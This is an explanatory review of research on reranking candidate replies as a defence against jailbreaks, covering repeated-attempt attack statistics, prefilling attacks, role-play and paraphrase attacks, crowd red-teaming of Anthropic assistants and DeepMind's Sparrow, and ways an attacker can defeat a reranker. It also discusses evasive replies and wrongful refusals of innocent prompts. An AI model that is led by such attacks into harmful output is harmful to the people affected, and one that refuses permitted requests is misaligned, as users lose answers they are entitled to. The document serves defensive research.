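With p = 0.001 and k = 1,000, the attacker succeeds with probability 1 − 0.999^1000, or about 63 per cent. The attacker needs 693 attempts for an even chance of success and 2,995 for a 95 per cent chance.

Reranking helps by lowering p, the probability that an attempt succeeds. If it reduces p from 20 per cent to 0.1 per cent, an attacker needs a thousand attempts on average instead of five. How much that matters depends on whether anything limits or detects repeated attempts, since a short script can send a thousand prompts.

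Real attempts don't all have the same chance of success. For n prompts with probabilities p_1 to p_n, the chance of at least one success is 1 − (1 − p_1)(1 − p_2)…(1 − p_n). For a given average, unequal probabilities favour the attacker. If 999 prompts never work and one always does, the average is still 0.001, but success is certain.

In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) studied how much more effective the best prompt becomes as the number of prompts grows. For each of 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances, they had a model write 100,000 requests for instructions, then estimated how likely each request was to elicit them. From samples of 100 to 1,000 requests, they forecast the highest probability among 10,000 to 90,000 others. The forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value 72 per cent of the time. Most measurements used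 the probability of a predetermined harmful sentence or keyword as a stand-in for useful instructions. The attackers in these tests did not adapt their prompts, so the results cover only what someone can find by trying many of them.

Variation has the opposite effect when it lies between the harmful requests themselves. Some requests give way almost at once and others resist for a long time, so fewer fall within k attempts than the average p would suggest. Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling*, describe this with a Beta distribution of success probabilities. For large k, the share of requests that have resisted every attempt is approximately

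Γ(α + β) / Γ(β) × k^−α

where Γ is the gamma function, which extends factorials to fractions. Take α = 0.4 and β = 4, which they use in a simulation. The average attempt succeeds 9 per cent of the time. If every request had exactly that probability, practically none would survive 1,000 attempts, whereas under the Beta distribution about 11 per cent do. The two parameters describe opposite ends of the curve. An attacker's returns from retrying depend on α, which reflects how many requests almost never work. A defender's returns from more candidates depend on β, which reflects how many prompts make nearly every candidate bad.

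Feng and colleagues tested three automated attacks on GPT-4.1-mini and Llama 3.1 8B, without a reranker, using 159 harmful requests from HarmBench, a standard collection. After 1,000 attempts per request, the attack success rate was between 72 and 100 per cent, depending on the attack, model and judge. They then tried to predict these figures from 100 attempts per request. Inserting each request's observed success rate into the formula for k attempts gave an average error of 12 percentage points, almost always an underestimate. This is because the formula assigns a probability of zero to any request for which all 100 attempts failed, and so predicts that no further attempt will succeed. The Beta method was off by 1.7 points. On GPT-4.1-mini, one attack was less successful than another on the first attempt but had overtaken it by the fifteenth, so a defence that looks best after one attempt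 may not be best after many.

### When safe candidates remain

When an attack produces harmful output only some of the time, a reranker can still have harmless outputs to choose from. In *Best-of-N Jailbreaking*, whose title refers to an attacker's repeated attempts and not to reranking, Hughes, Price and colleagues (2024) randomly varied prompts until a model gave a harmful reply. They then gave each successful prompt to the same model another 100 times. Overall, the model gave a harmful reply only about 20 per cent of the time. For text prompts the average was 30 per cent, ranging from 15 per cent for Gemini 1.5 Pro to 46 per cent for Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Images averaged 25 per cent and spoken prompts 15 per cent.

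These figures favour reranking. Even at 46 per cent, eight independent candidates would all be harmful only 0.2 per cent of the time, so a reranker that recognised the safe ones could stop nearly every such attack. But each figure is an average over prompts, and an average of 20 per cent can come from very different rates on individual prompts. The table compares three invented cases with eight candidates per prompt.

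| Chance that a candidate is harmful | Perfect ranking | Random ranking | Inverted ranking |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% on every prompt | 0.0003% | 20% | 83% |
| 90% on a tenth of prompts, 12% on the rest | 4.3% | 20% | 68% |
| 100% on a fifth of prompts, 0% on the rest | 20% | 20% | 20% |

In the last case, the candidates for each prompt are all harmful or all safe, so reranking them makes no difference. Something similar happened when Hughes and colleagues set the temperature, which controls the randomness of sampling, to zero. Most prompts then consistently worked or consistently failed, although the average success rate rose only slightly. A system that samples its candidates with little randomness would get near-copies of one output, leaving the reranker almost nothing to choose from.

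*Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (Angell, Singhal and colleagues, 2026) later measured the variation between prompts more directly. Five open models each received 313 harmful requests, without any jailbreak, and produced 10,000 replies to each request. When Llama 3.1 8B always chose the most probable next word, it gave a harmful reply to 1.6 per cent of the requests. With random sampling, 74 per cent of the requests drew at least one harmful reply in 10,000. For Olmo 3 7B, the figures were 0.3 and 18 per cent. An automated judge decided which replies were harmful, and with so many samples even rare mistakes could matter. If it wrongly flagged one reply in 10,000 on average, 63 per cent of requests would be counted as drawing a harmful reply even if none did.

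Angell and colleagues also had another model rephrase each request in 25 ways, without trying to make it more effective. The probability of harmful output still sometimes changed by several orders of magnitude. For Qwen2.5 7B, it was 0.02 per cent for the original wording of a question about spreading xenophobic attitudes and 45 per cent for the most harmful paraphrase. With eight independent candidates, the paraphrase raises the chance that at least one is harmful from 0.16 to 99 per cent, but the chance that all eight are harmful is still only 0.17 per cent. The reranker therefore almost always has a safe candidate to choose, but the system now depends on it for nearly every reply instead of very few.

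How much prompts differ in their rate of flagged output also depends on the model. *Escaping Alignment* (Biroli, 2026) fitted attack data from open models and found that a prompt one standard deviation above the middle produced flagged output about six times as often as the middle prompt for Qwen2.5 7B, but only 1.7 times as often for the 3B version. The absolute rates are less informative than this spread, because Biroli adjusted the strength of the attack to give rates of a few per cent, and a human check of the 3B model's replies found that only 14 per cent of those flagged by the main judge were harmful.

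Another reason not to apply the 20 per cent figure to a system with a reranker is that Hughes and colleagues kept prompts that had produced one harmful reply, whereas an attacker facing a reranker keeps prompts that defeat the whole system. Suppose that one in 10,000 of the prompts an attacker tries makes candidates harmful 99 per cent of the time, and the rest do so 20 per cent of the time. Against a single output, nearly every success comes from the common prompts. Against eight candidates and a perfect reranker, the attacker succeeds only about once in 10,500 attempts, but 97 per cent of those successes come from the rare prompts. Each rare prompt then works 92 per cent of the time, and the attacker can reuse it or pass it on. Reranking therefore greatly increases the number of attempts needed for a first success but does little to prevent later successes with the same prompt.

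### A fixed refusal as a candidate

A simple defence against prompts that make every generated candidate unacceptable is to add a fixed response, such as "I can't help with that", and rank it with the rest. The prompt cannot affect this response, so if a refusal is acceptable, the list always contains an acceptable candidate. A perfect reranker's error on such prompts then falls from 100 per cent to zero.

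The refusal's score also serves as a cut-off, which a reward model trained on comparisons does not otherwise provide. The system can abstain whenever no generated reply scores higher than the refusal. This works only if the reward model compares refusals with answers sensibly, and an attacker will try to disrupt that comparison.

An imperfect reranker may still pass over the refusal. Suppose all eight generated candidates are harmful and the refusal is the ninth. A reranker that returns the best candidate half the time fails the other half, one that picks at random fails 89 per cent of the time, and one that inverts the ranking always fails. Drawing more candidates does not help the first reranker and makes the random one worse, because the list still contains only one refusal.

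Alternatively, the system can keep the refusal out of the ranking and return it only when no candidate passes a filter. *Conformal Language Modeling via Posterior Sampling* (2026) uses a version of this in tests of factual accuracy, with up to 50 attempts before the system abstains. *LATTS* (2025), which concerns step-by-step reasoning, lists stopping with "I don't know" as one of four options when the system rejects every proposed step. Another option is to continue with the highest-scoring rejected step. That may be reasonable in a mathematics problem, where the alternative is no answer, but as a safety rule it would let a prompt succeed by making every candidate harmful. A fallback refusal doesn't have to outscore other candidates, so it can't lose to a harmful answer that a reward model scores higher for its detail. However, the filter must still reject every harmful candidate, because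 a single mistake lets one through.

Both designs can lose useful answers, even when the reranker rewards more than harmlessness. Small error rates add up because innocent prompts far outnumber attacks. If one prompt in a thousand is an attack and the system wrongly refuses 2 per cent of the others, it loses about 20 useful answers for every attack it receives. Refusing can also be unsafe on some prompts. For example, someone who has mixed bleach and vinegar and asks what to do about the fumes needs to be told to get into fresh air.

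## How did rerankers fare on adversarial test sets and against human attackers?

Researchers tested rerankers against deliberately misleading input before jailbreaks became a common problem. Three studies from 2021 and 2022 cover a system that answers questions about a text, a group of Anthropic assistants, and DeepMind's assistant Sparrow. In all three, the systems with a reranker were harder to mislead than the baselines. The generators in these systems were far weaker than current ones. As far as the published accounts show, nobody designed an attack with the reranker in mind, so the results are weak evidence about adaptive attacks.

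### Choosing answers by the names they share with the question

In SQuAD, a standard reading test, a system has to pick out the words in a passage that answer a question. In 2017, Jia and Liang showed that adding an unrelated sentence to the passage easily led such systems to wrong answers. Majumder, Samant and Durrett (2021), in *Model Agnostic Answer Reranking System for Adversarial Question Answering*, tried to prevent these errors with a very simple reranker.

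Their candidates are stretches of the passage instead of newly written text. The base model lists its ten most probable answers. A second program finds the names of people, places and other things in the question and in every sentence that contains a candidate. The reranker then gives each sentence l the score

score(l) = |NER(l) ∩ NER(q)|

where q is the question and NER(·) is the set of words that occur inside names. The score is thus the number of name words that the sentence shares with the question. The system returns the candidate from the highest-scoring sentence. If sentences tie, or one sentence contains several candidates, it keeps the base model's order among them. The method needs no retraining and works with any model that assigns probabilities to possible answers.

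In an invented example, the question is which river runs past the Fairmont Mill in Ashbury, and the passage says "The Fairmont Mill in Ashbury stands on the Tarn." An attacker adds "The Belmont Mill in Norwell stands on the Dee", and the base model ranks "the Dee" first. The true sentence shares the words Fairmont, Mill and Ashbury with the question and scores 3, while the added one shares only Mill and scores 1, so the reranker returns "the Tarn". The rule works because the attacker must keep the added sentence from correctly answering the question, and did so by changing the names.

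Majumder and colleagues tried the rule on two base models, BiDAF and the newer, stronger BERT. They compared it with two more elaborate defences, QAInfoMax, which changes how the model learns, and the Syntactic Leveraging Network (SLN), which adds a component that represents sentence structure. The table gives F1 scores, which measure from 0 to 100 how well the words of the returned answer match those of the correct one. AddSent and AddOneSent are two versions of Jia and Liang's test, and AddOneSent is the milder one for BERT.

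| System | Clean questions | AddSent | AddOneSent |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | 89.4 | 40.9 | 54.6 |
| BERT with QAInfoMax | 87.7 | 41.8 | 55.5 |
| BERT with reranker | 80.2 | 61.2 | 71.3 |
| BiDAF | 72.4 | 21.4 | – |
| BiDAF with SLN | 72.3 | 22.8 | – |
| BiDAF with reranker | 72.3 | 45.4 | 46.1 |

On AddSent, the reranker raised BERT's score by 20 points and more than doubled BiDAF's, while the other defences added about one point each. BERT with the reranker still scored 19 points lower on the adversarial questions than on the clean ones.

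The reranker also lowered BERT's score on clean questions by 9.2 points. It raised BERT's average over the whole test from 68.0 to 71.8, but 44 per cent of the questions were adversarial. At these scores, the reranker improves the average only if more than 31 per cent of questions come with a misleading sentence. If 1 per cent did, it would lower the average from 88.9 to 80.0. BiDAF lost almost nothing on clean questions. Majumder and colleagues suggest that BiDAF itself relies more on matching words than BERT does, so its choices already agreed more closely with the reranker's.

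One of their examples shows where the losses come from. The question is how long the fighting lasted in the Seven Years' War, and according to the passage, the fighting in mainland North America was largely over in six years. An earlier sentence gives the name of the whole conflict, the Seven Years' War. The reranker ranks that sentence higher because it contains the name in the question, and the system answers "Seven". The sentence with the right answer mentions North America, Jumonville Glen and Montreal, none of which is in the question.

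The rule also ignores what kind of answer the question calls for. When asked how an attempt to establish a Scottish Assembly went in 1979, the system answered "Scottish devolution referendum" instead of "failed". Majumder and colleagues note that a more powerful reranker might avoid such errors, but one trained on examples could learn the same superficial patterns as BERT.

An attacker who knew the rule could defeat it without technical skill. In the invented example, the attacker could simply add "The Fairmont Mill in Ashbury once belonged to a family from the Dee." This sentence also scores 3, so it ties with the true sentence, and the system returns "the Dee" if the base model ranks that answer higher. If the true sentence had called the mill "it", as sentences in the middle of a passage often do, the added sentence would score higher than the true one.

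Majumder and colleagues did not test such rewritten sentences, but they tried a second published attack, the universal triggers of Wallace and colleagues (2019). A trigger is a nearly meaningless string of words that an attacker can add to any passage for a given type of question. The one for "where" questions contains "new york", the wrong answer the attacker wants. With the reranker, BiDAF's F1 on "where" questions rose from 63.5 to 68.8. It rose by less than two points on "who" and "when" questions and fell from 51.9 to 51.6 on "why" questions. The triggers did not lower ordinary BERT's score, probably because Wallace and colleagues had made them for BiDAF, so a reranker had no lost score to recover.

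Majumder and colleagues argue that if counting shared names beats purpose-built methods by such a margin, the test is too easy to show whether any defence works. A more complex defence that did well on the test might have learned to count names too. They do not present their own rule as a serious defence, and they point out that adding distracting sentences doesn't necessarily resemble a real-world threat.

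### Anthropic's four assistants

Human attackers can respond to what a system does. *Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms* (Ganguli, Lovitt and colleagues, 2022) reports on 38,961 attacks that 324 paid crowdworkers made on Anthropic's assistants. In open-ended conversations, the workers tried to make an assistant say something harmful, and they judged for themselves what counted as harmful. The assistants came in four kinds and three sizes, with 2.7, 13 and 52 billion parameters (the numbers adjusted during training).

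The plain assistant was a language model with one sample conversation in its prompt to show it the format. The prompted assistant had 14 sample conversations in which an assistant was helpful, honest and harmless. The third kind added a reranker to the prompted assistant. The generator wrote 16 replies to each message, and a reward model, which Anthropic calls a preference model, ranked them by harmlessness. For the fourth kind, Anthropic used reinforcement learning to train the generator to write replies that the preference model scored highly.

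Every assistant showed the attacker two replies to each message and asked which was more harmful. For the reranked assistant, these were the two that the preference model rated least harmful. The attacker therefore had a better chance than against ordinary best-of-N. Suppose that each of the 16 replies is independently harmful with probability τ and that the reranker is perfect. The attacker then sees a harmful reply whenever at most one of the 16 is safe, which has probability

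τ^16 + 16τ^15(1 − τ)

For τ = 0.9, the attacker's chance of success is 51 per cent with reranking, compared with 99 per cent for an assistant that shows two replies without reranking. It would be 19 per cent if the system showed only the best reply. For τ = 0.5, reranking reduces the attacker's chance from 75 per cent to 0.03 per cent.

Ganguli and colleagues measured harm in two ways. After each conversation, the attacker rated their own success from 0 to 4. A preference model also scored every reply, and the researchers used the lowest score in each conversation. The paper charts the averages without printing their values, but the text describes how the assistants compare.

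| Assistant | Attacks | Success by attackers' own ratings | Harm by preference model | Trend with size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 5,152 | Baseline | Baseline | Flat |
| Prompted | 21,957 | No discernible difference from plain | Little difference from plain | Flat |
| Reranked | 3,981 | Lowest of the four | Low at every size | Flat |
| Reinforcement learning | 7,871 | Higher than for reranked | Falls with size, and equals reranked at 52 billion | Improves, but only by the preference model's scores |

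Prompting the assistant with sample conversations that showed good behaviour made no clear difference. This surprised Ganguli and colleagues because the same prompt had reduced toxic output in earlier tests. They suggest that the ready-made prompts in those tests were less adversarial than a live conversation. Adding reranking to the same prompted generator made it the hardest assistant to attack. The two assistants differed mainly in the choice among 16 replies, so this is fairly direct evidence that the generator still produced safer replies under attack and that the preference model could find them.

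A reranked assistant with 2.7 billion parameters in its generator was about as hard to attack as one with 52 billion. This flat trend is harder to interpret because Ganguli and colleagues always paired a generator with a preference model of the same size, so a better reranker may have offset a generator that was more capable of harm. They did not try a small generator with a large reranker or vary the number of replies.

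### How much of the result is real?

The preference model's scores favour the reranked assistant because the system picks the replies with the highest harmlessness scores, and the experiment then measures harmlessness with the same kind of model. If the model wrongly rated some harmful replies as safe, the reranker would tend to pick them and the measurement would count them as safe. The assistant trained by reinforcement learning has the same advantage, since its training maximised that score, and this may be why it improves with size only on the preference model's scores.

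The reranked assistant also came first in the attackers' own ratings, which don't have this flaw but are imprecise. When three reviewers reread 500 attacks on each of two other assistants, their ratings and the attacker's agreed only moderately. Fleiss's kappa, a measure of agreement that is 0 for chance and 1 for perfect agreement, was 0.32 for the five-point scale and 0.49 when the ratings were reduced to success or failure. Such noise is more likely to hide a difference between assistants than to create one. The attackers didn't know which assistant they were talking to, so they could not have favoured one.

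Ganguli and colleagues also checked whether their results could be explained by some assistants having faced weaker attackers. About 80 per cent of all attacks came from roughly 50 people, and some workers were much better at the task than others. The main results were the same in a statistical model that accounted for each worker's skill, the harmfulness of what they set out to do and the website that had recruited them.

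Ganguli and colleagues believe that the reranked assistant tended to be harmless by being evasive, which is a bigger reason to doubt its advantage. This is their impression from reading conversations. They did not count the evasive replies or compare the assistants with those replies removed, so the study doesn't show how much of the advantage evasiveness explains.

Evasion is a plausible result of this reranker's training data. *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai, Jones and colleagues, 2022), from the same company, describes how the data were collected. Workers who asked for help chose the better of two replies at each turn, while those who attacked chose the worse one, so the attack conversations got steadily worse. Bai and colleagues did this to explore bad behaviour thoroughly, but they concede that it is probably not ideal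 for teaching good behaviour. Such conversations provide many comparisons between bad replies and worse ones, but far fewer examples of good replies to hostile messages.

They also found that a preference model trained mainly to judge harmlessness did much worse than chance at judging helpfulness, meaning it tended to prefer the less helpful reply, and vice versa. Training on both kinds of data largely fixed this, especially in larger models. The reranker in the attack experiment was trained on both, so a complete lack of helpfulness data doesn't explain its evasiveness.

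An evasive reply is acceptable when a worker asks for help with a crime, and choosing it should count in the reranker's favour. But every conversation in this experiment was an attack, so the results don't show how often the assistant would evade innocent prompts or whether people would have found it useful.

Some attacks succeeded against every kind of assistant. In one conversation, the reranked assistant began by answering a harmful question and became reluctant only as the requests got worse. Someone would have to examine the 14 rejected replies to tell whether the assistant had failed to generate a safe reply or the reranker had failed to choose one.

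### DeepMind's Sparrow

DeepMind combined the two methods that Anthropic had compared in Sparrow, a research assistant that could look up evidence on the internet. It trained Sparrow by reinforcement learning and also reranked its replies. In *Improving alignment of dialogue agents via targeted human judgements* (2022), Sparrow generates eight replies and ranks them with two kinds of model. A preference model estimates which reply people would like best, and a rule model estimates whether a reply breaks one of DeepMind's rules, such as the one against threatening statements.

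The rules gave attackers a more specific target than "something harmful". Participants talked to Sparrow and tried to trick it into breaking a rule, and raters judged separately whether it had broken each one. DeepMind used the conversations to measure Sparrow's failures and to train the rule model.

Participants got the full system, which used reinforcement learning and reranking, to break a rule 8 per cent of the time. According to DeepMind's *Building safer dialogue agents* (2022), the original dialogue model broke the rules roughly three times as often, which implies a rate of about 24 per cent. *Improving alignment of dialogue agents via targeted human judgements* shows the rates for the other versions, with and without reranking, only in charts.

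| System | Rate of rule-breaking under attack |
|---|---|
| Original dialogue model | About 24%, from "roughly 3x" |
| Sparrow, with reinforcement learning and reranking of eight replies | 8% |

The drop from 24 to 8 per cent is therefore the combined effect of everything DeepMind changed, so these two figures don't show how much reranking contributed.

They do show that the reranker was far from the ideal case. If eight independent replies each broke a rule 24 per cent of the time, all eight would do so only about once in 90,000 messages. Conversations with several turns give the attacker more chances, but far too few to explain a failure rate of 8 per cent. Some conversations must have made most of the eight replies break a rule, or led the models to misjudge them, even after reinforcement learning had made the generator safer.

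DeepMind also measured whether Sparrow was useful. When people asked it factual questions, they judged its answers plausible and supported by evidence 78 per cent of the time, a large improvement on the baselines. An assistant that evaded every question could not have scored so well. But factual questions are a weak test for excess caution, which is most likely when a reranker handles innocent questions about sensitive subjects such as medicine or the law.

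### What these tests can establish

The studies differ in how much freedom they gave the attacker.

| Test | Knowledge of the reranker | Chance to adapt | Number of tries |
|---|---|---|---|
| AddSent, AddOneSent and universal triggers | None, since the attacks are older than the reranker | None | Fixed material for each question |
| Anthropic's assistants | None, since attackers did not know which assistant they faced | Only to the replies they saw | Usually one to four messages per conversation |
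| Sparrow | DeepMind does not mention telling participants about it | Only to the replies they saw | Limited to conversations in the study |

A fixed test set exposes every defence to the same attacks, and anyone can repeat the comparison. A system that fails the test has a real weakness. But a good score is only evidence that the system resists the particular trick in the test, and the name-counting rule is an extreme example of this narrowness. The score also becomes less informative once developers know the test, because they can build a defence around its quirks without making the system harder to mislead in other ways.

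People are less predictable than a test set, and Anthropic's workers tried a wide range of subjects, from insults to subtle misinformation. But they had little reason to persist with a difficult attack. Anthropic paid most of them $7.50 to $9.50 for each set of five conversations, whether or not the attacks worked, and they could finish at least two sets an hour, which is at most six minutes per conversation. Some workers saved time by filling in a template that asked for an insulting term beginning with a given letter for some group.

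Ganguli and colleagues report that the crowd missed at least one important kind of attack. Anthropic's own staff got offensive output from the assistant trained by reinforcement learning by asking it to play a malevolent character. The published data contain no role-play attacks of this kind, although such attacks need no specialist knowledge and many later jailbreaks use the same idea. The data also contain no attempts to obtain harmful computer code. Ganguli and colleagues were not sure that the workers could tell whether a reply was dangerous when the request needed expertise, such as a request for instructions for making a bomb.

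Even a large number of attacks can miss a trick that always works but is rarely tried. The crowd made 1,273 attacks on the largest reranked assistant. If a trick defeated it every time but appeared in only one conversation in 5,000, there would be a 78 per cent chance that nobody in the experiment found it. Feng and colleagues later used automated attacks, trying each harmful request nearly as many times as the whole crowd attacked this assistant.

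In Anthropic's and DeepMind's experiments, the defender was the side that could adapt. Anthropic trained its preference model on the crowd's attacks on the largest prompted assistant, so the reranker had already been trained on very similar material when the same crowd made other attacks on the reranked assistant. DeepMind likewise kept adding its participants' conversations to Sparrow's training data. This is a sensible way to build a reranker, but it makes the test easier than one against new attackers with new ideas.

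The comparison between Anthropic's assistants is good evidence that reranking helps against casual attackers, because the attackers were randomly assigned to assistants and their own ratings support the result. Testing reranking against determined attackers would require a different experiment. Anthropic could have told the workers that a model was choosing among 16 replies, shown them its scores and the rejected replies, and paid them for each harmful reply that got through.

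## Does reranking stop jailbreak prompts on current assistants?

In tests from 2025 and 2026, best-of-N made one well-known jailbreak less successful, but it still worked on 14 to 66 per cent of harmful requests. The tests used small open models to generate the outputs, so the results are only indirect evidence about the leading assistants of 2026.

### Choosing among replies with a fixed opening

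The jailbreak is called the prefilling attack. Some services let the caller supply the first words of a language model's reply, and the model continues from there. In an example from *SAFFRON-1* (Qiu, Li and colleagues, 2025), the attacker asks about distributing pirated films and software and makes the reply begin "Step 1: Prepare the content:". A refusal would be an odd way to continue, so the model tends to carry on with the instructions. The paper cites earlier work in which this attack succeeded every time against Anthropic's Claude 3 and 3.5.

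Their generator was Llama 3 8B, an open model from Meta, and their reranker was Llama Guard 3 1B, a small safety classifier also from Meta. They fixed the first ten tokens (words or pieces of words) of each reply, let the generator add up to 32 more, and excluded the fixed tokens from the safety evaluation.

One study compared best-of-N with two methods that score partial replies during generation. Beam search extends several partial replies and keeps those with the best scores. Monte Carlo tree search explores branching continuations and can look several steps ahead before choosing one. With a budget of about 90 TFLOP, or 90 trillion arithmetic operations, the attack success rate was about 50 per cent for best-of-N, 70 per cent for beam search and 80 per cent for Monte Carlo tree search.

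This order is surprising because both searches do well on reasoning problems. Qiu and colleagues attribute it to the computation needed for scoring. Best-of-N calls the reranker once for each finished reply, whereas a search calls it for every option at every step. For example, comparing four possible next tokens at each of 32 positions would take 128 calls for a single reply. At that rate, even a classifier an eighth the size of the generator uses a lot of computation, which best-of-N can use to draw more candidates instead.

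They add that reasoning problems usually have one right answer, so a system can check its solutions by taking a vote. A harmful request has no single right answer, because there are many ways to refuse it or steer the conversation elsewhere. The lack of a vote may explain why the searches lost an advantage they have elsewhere, but it doesn't explain why they fell behind best-of-N, which didn't use voting in this test either.

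Qiu and colleagues also claim that exploring more options makes a search less efficient. When beam search tried four continuations of each partial reply instead of two, attack success fell from 78 to 56 per cent, but the computation rose from 122 to 320 TFLOP. They define efficiency as

log(L / computation) / attack success rate

where L is an upper limit on the computation. With their choice of L = 500 TFLOP, efficiency drops from 1.80 to 0.80. With L = 5,000 it would rise slightly, from 4.75 to 4.89, so the claim depends on an arbitrary number. A direct comparison is more convincing, since beam search at 320 TFLOP was no safer than best-of-N at 90. The success rates they print for this part of the study are all multiples of 1/32, which suggests that it used only 32 prompts. However, the three methods came out in the same order on the full test set.

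### Scoring every next token at once

Qiu and colleagues' remedy, Saffron-1, is a beam search with a cheaper way of scoring. An ordinary scoring model takes a partial reply s, followed by a possible next token a, and returns one number, R(sa). Their model reads s once and returns a number for every token in the vocabulary, so that

M(s)_a ≈ R(sa)

A single call then replaces many. At each step, the search considers only the generator's most probable next tokens, which together make up about 80 per cent of the probability. It keeps the N extended replies with the highest predicted scores.

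To train this model, they collected four million scores by running Llama Guard on conversations from a public Anthropic dataset after every token. They then fine-tuned a copy of Llama Guard to predict each score from the text before the latest token. The original scores ranged from −10 to +10, and most predictions were within 1 of them. The search excludes tokens that never occur in the training data, because the model has no basis for scoring them. This rules out non-English tokens, which would be a serious restriction for an assistant that has to answer in many languages.

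The table gives attack success rates on two sets of harmful requests, with every defence using as much computation as best-of-32.

| Method | Ai2 Refusals | HEx-PHI |
|---|---|---|
| No defence | 66.0% | 89.7% |
| Monte Carlo tree search | 43.5% | 79.4% |
| Beam search | 41.5% | 75.8% |
| Best-of-32 | 28.5% | 58.2% |
| Saffron-1 | 17.5% | 40.9% |

Saffron-1 needed about 60 TFLOP to reduce attack success to around 40 per cent, whereas the best of the other methods needed about 190. Judging partial replies therefore has some promise, provided that each judgement takes little compute.

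These rates are all still high for a defence. Best-of-32 failed on 58 per cent of HEx-PHI requests. If each candidate had independently had an 89.7 per cent chance of being harmful, all 32 would have been harmful on only 3 per cent of requests. The fixed opening is probably one reason for the gap, because it pushes all 32 candidates towards the same kind of answer.

More computation reduces attack success slowly. When Qiu and colleagues widened Saffron-1's search from 1 to 64 partial replies, attack success fell from 82.7 to 33.6 per cent, so each doubling removed on average about 14 per cent of the remaining successes. At that pace, reaching 1 per cent would take about 23 more doublings, which would widen the search to several hundred million partial replies.

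The Saffron-1 paper compares some of the system's replies to harmful requests with those of DeepAlign, a defence that trains the generator to resist prefilling. DeepAlign began 77 per cent of its replies with "I cannot fulfill your request", while Saffron-1's refusals were more varied, and it directed a user who asked about suicide to a crisis line. These examples are encouraging, but they don't show whether the system stays useful, and the paper did not measure its effect on innocent requests. Llama Guard scores only safety, so when every candidate is safe, the choice may depend on small score differences that have nothing to do with quality.

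### Using a general reward model

A reward model that judges overall quality avoids that problem, but it may be worse at recognising harm. *Gradient-Guided Reward Optimization for Inference-time Alignment* (Lin and Zhang, 2026) tested such models as rerankers on HEx-PHI. Lin and Zhang started each reply with "Sure, I can help with that." and allowed up to 256 tokens, enough for the generator to give real instructions or change course. The table compares the attack success rate with and without best-of-64.

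| Generator | Reward model | No reranking | Best-of-64 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | Skywork-Reward-V2, 8B | 54.0% | 34.3% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | GRM, 3B | 67.8% | 65.9% |
| Qwen3-8B | Skywork-Reward-V2, 8B | 25.0% | 14.0% |

The first two rows are averages over four runs. The Qwen3 figures come from one run on 100 prompts, so each could easily be off by several points.

With Llama 3.2 3B, reranking 64 candidates made almost no difference. The drop of 1.9 points is about as large as the variation between runs. On ordinary prompts, however, the same reward model raised the average helpfulness score from 7.66 to 8.11 out of 10 and accuracy on a set of science questions from 80 to 86 per cent. Either this generator produced very few safe candidates under attack, or the reward model failed to prefer them. Lin and Zhang changed the generator and the reward model together, so their experiment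 can't distinguish between these explanations. It does show that a reranker that works on ordinary prompts may not work against a jailbreak.

With Llama 3.1 8B, best-of-64 made the system both safer and more useful. The helpfulness score, judged by Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, rose from 8.03 to 8.67. On XSTest, a set of harmless questions that can look dangerous, the refusal rate fell from 6.0 to 0.4 per cent. Lin and Zhang counted refusals by looking for stock phrases, so they would have missed evasive replies that used other wording. Even so, the system doesn't seem to have reduced harmful replies by refusing everything.

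They also tried rejection sampling, which compares each candidate's score with a preset target and is more likely to accept candidates that score closer to it. This reduced attack success only to 47.1 per cent, compared with 34.3 per cent for best-of-64. One likely reason is that a candidate can meet a target for quality and still be harmful.

Lin and Zhang's own method improves the candidates as well as choosing among them. When the generator is very uncertain about the next token, the system uses the reward model's gradient to estimate which token would raise the score, then inserts that token. The generator continues from there. The system tries up to eight versions of the passage and keeps the one with the highest score. This reduced attack success to 26.2 per cent.

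Removing the inserted tokens, while still choosing the best version of each passage, raised attack success from 26 to 38 per cent. The reward model was the same in both cases, so the difference came from the candidates. At least for Llama 3.1 8B, part of the problem is that the generator produces too little safe text to choose from, which better reranking alone would not fix.

### Systems with a limit on harm

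With a single reward score, helpfulness can outweigh harm, as in the bathroom example. Developers have tried to prevent this by scoring harm separately and setting a limit on it. Two such systems have published results, but these concern harmful questions asked without a jailbreak.

Ji, Ramesh and colleagues (2025), in *Almost Surely Safe Alignment of Large Language Models at Inference-Time*, present InferenceGuard, which gives each reply a safety budget. The budget starts at z_0 = d, and each new token changes it according to

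z_(t+1) = (z_t − c_t) / γ

where c_t is the harm that a safety model assigns to the token and γ is a discount factor. Once the budget reaches zero, the system treats the reply as infinitely bad, or in practice gives it a very large penalty. Suppose that γ is 1, the budget is 1, and three parts of a reply cost 0.2, 0.3 and 0.6. The budget ends at −0.1, and the system rejects the reply however helpful it is. To avoid reaching that point, a small network reads the generator's internal state and estimates how each partial reply is likely to turn out, and a search keeps the most promising ones.

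Ji and colleagues prove that an ideal version of this system gives safe replies with probability one, provided that some way of replying stays within the budget. "Safe" here means safe according to the safety model. If that model rates a harmful reply as safe, the user can still receive it without violating the guarantee. The working system only approximates the ideal one. It gave safe replies 100 per cent of the time with Beaver-7B-v3, a generator that already had safety training, and 91 per cent with Alpaca-7B, which had none. Ji and colleagues say they do not address robustness to attackers, so neither figure measures resistance to jailbreaks.

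Chittepu, Joshi and colleagues (2026), in *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation*, keep ordinary best-of-N and change only the score, to

r − λc

where r is a reward model's estimate of helpfulness, c is a cost model's estimate of harm, and λ sets how much harm counts. A developer would usually choose λ by hand. Chittepu and colleagues instead choose a limit on the average cost and calculate the λ that just meets it, using 2,000 sample prompts with 20 replies each. In their theory, a larger λ never raises the average cost, so a program can find the right value quickly by repeatedly halving the range it has to search.

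With Llama 3.2 3B and 20 candidates, the average cost was −3.50 when λ was zero (lower is safer). Reducing it to −4 required a λ of 0.6, and reducing it to −4.5 required 17.4, a value at which helpfulness hardly affects the choice. No value of λ could reduce it to −5, because the generator didn't produce enough low-cost replies. Lin and Zhang's experiment points to the same shortage of safe candidates, but here it occurred without an attacker.

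A limit on average harm is a weak protection against jailbreaks, since a system can meet it while giving a few very harmful replies. The limit also depends on the prompts the developer used to choose λ. Chittepu and colleagues allow for some uncertainty by resampling those prompts many times and taking a value near the top of the resulting range. But if the sample contains no jailbreaks, resampling it won't show how the system responds to them.

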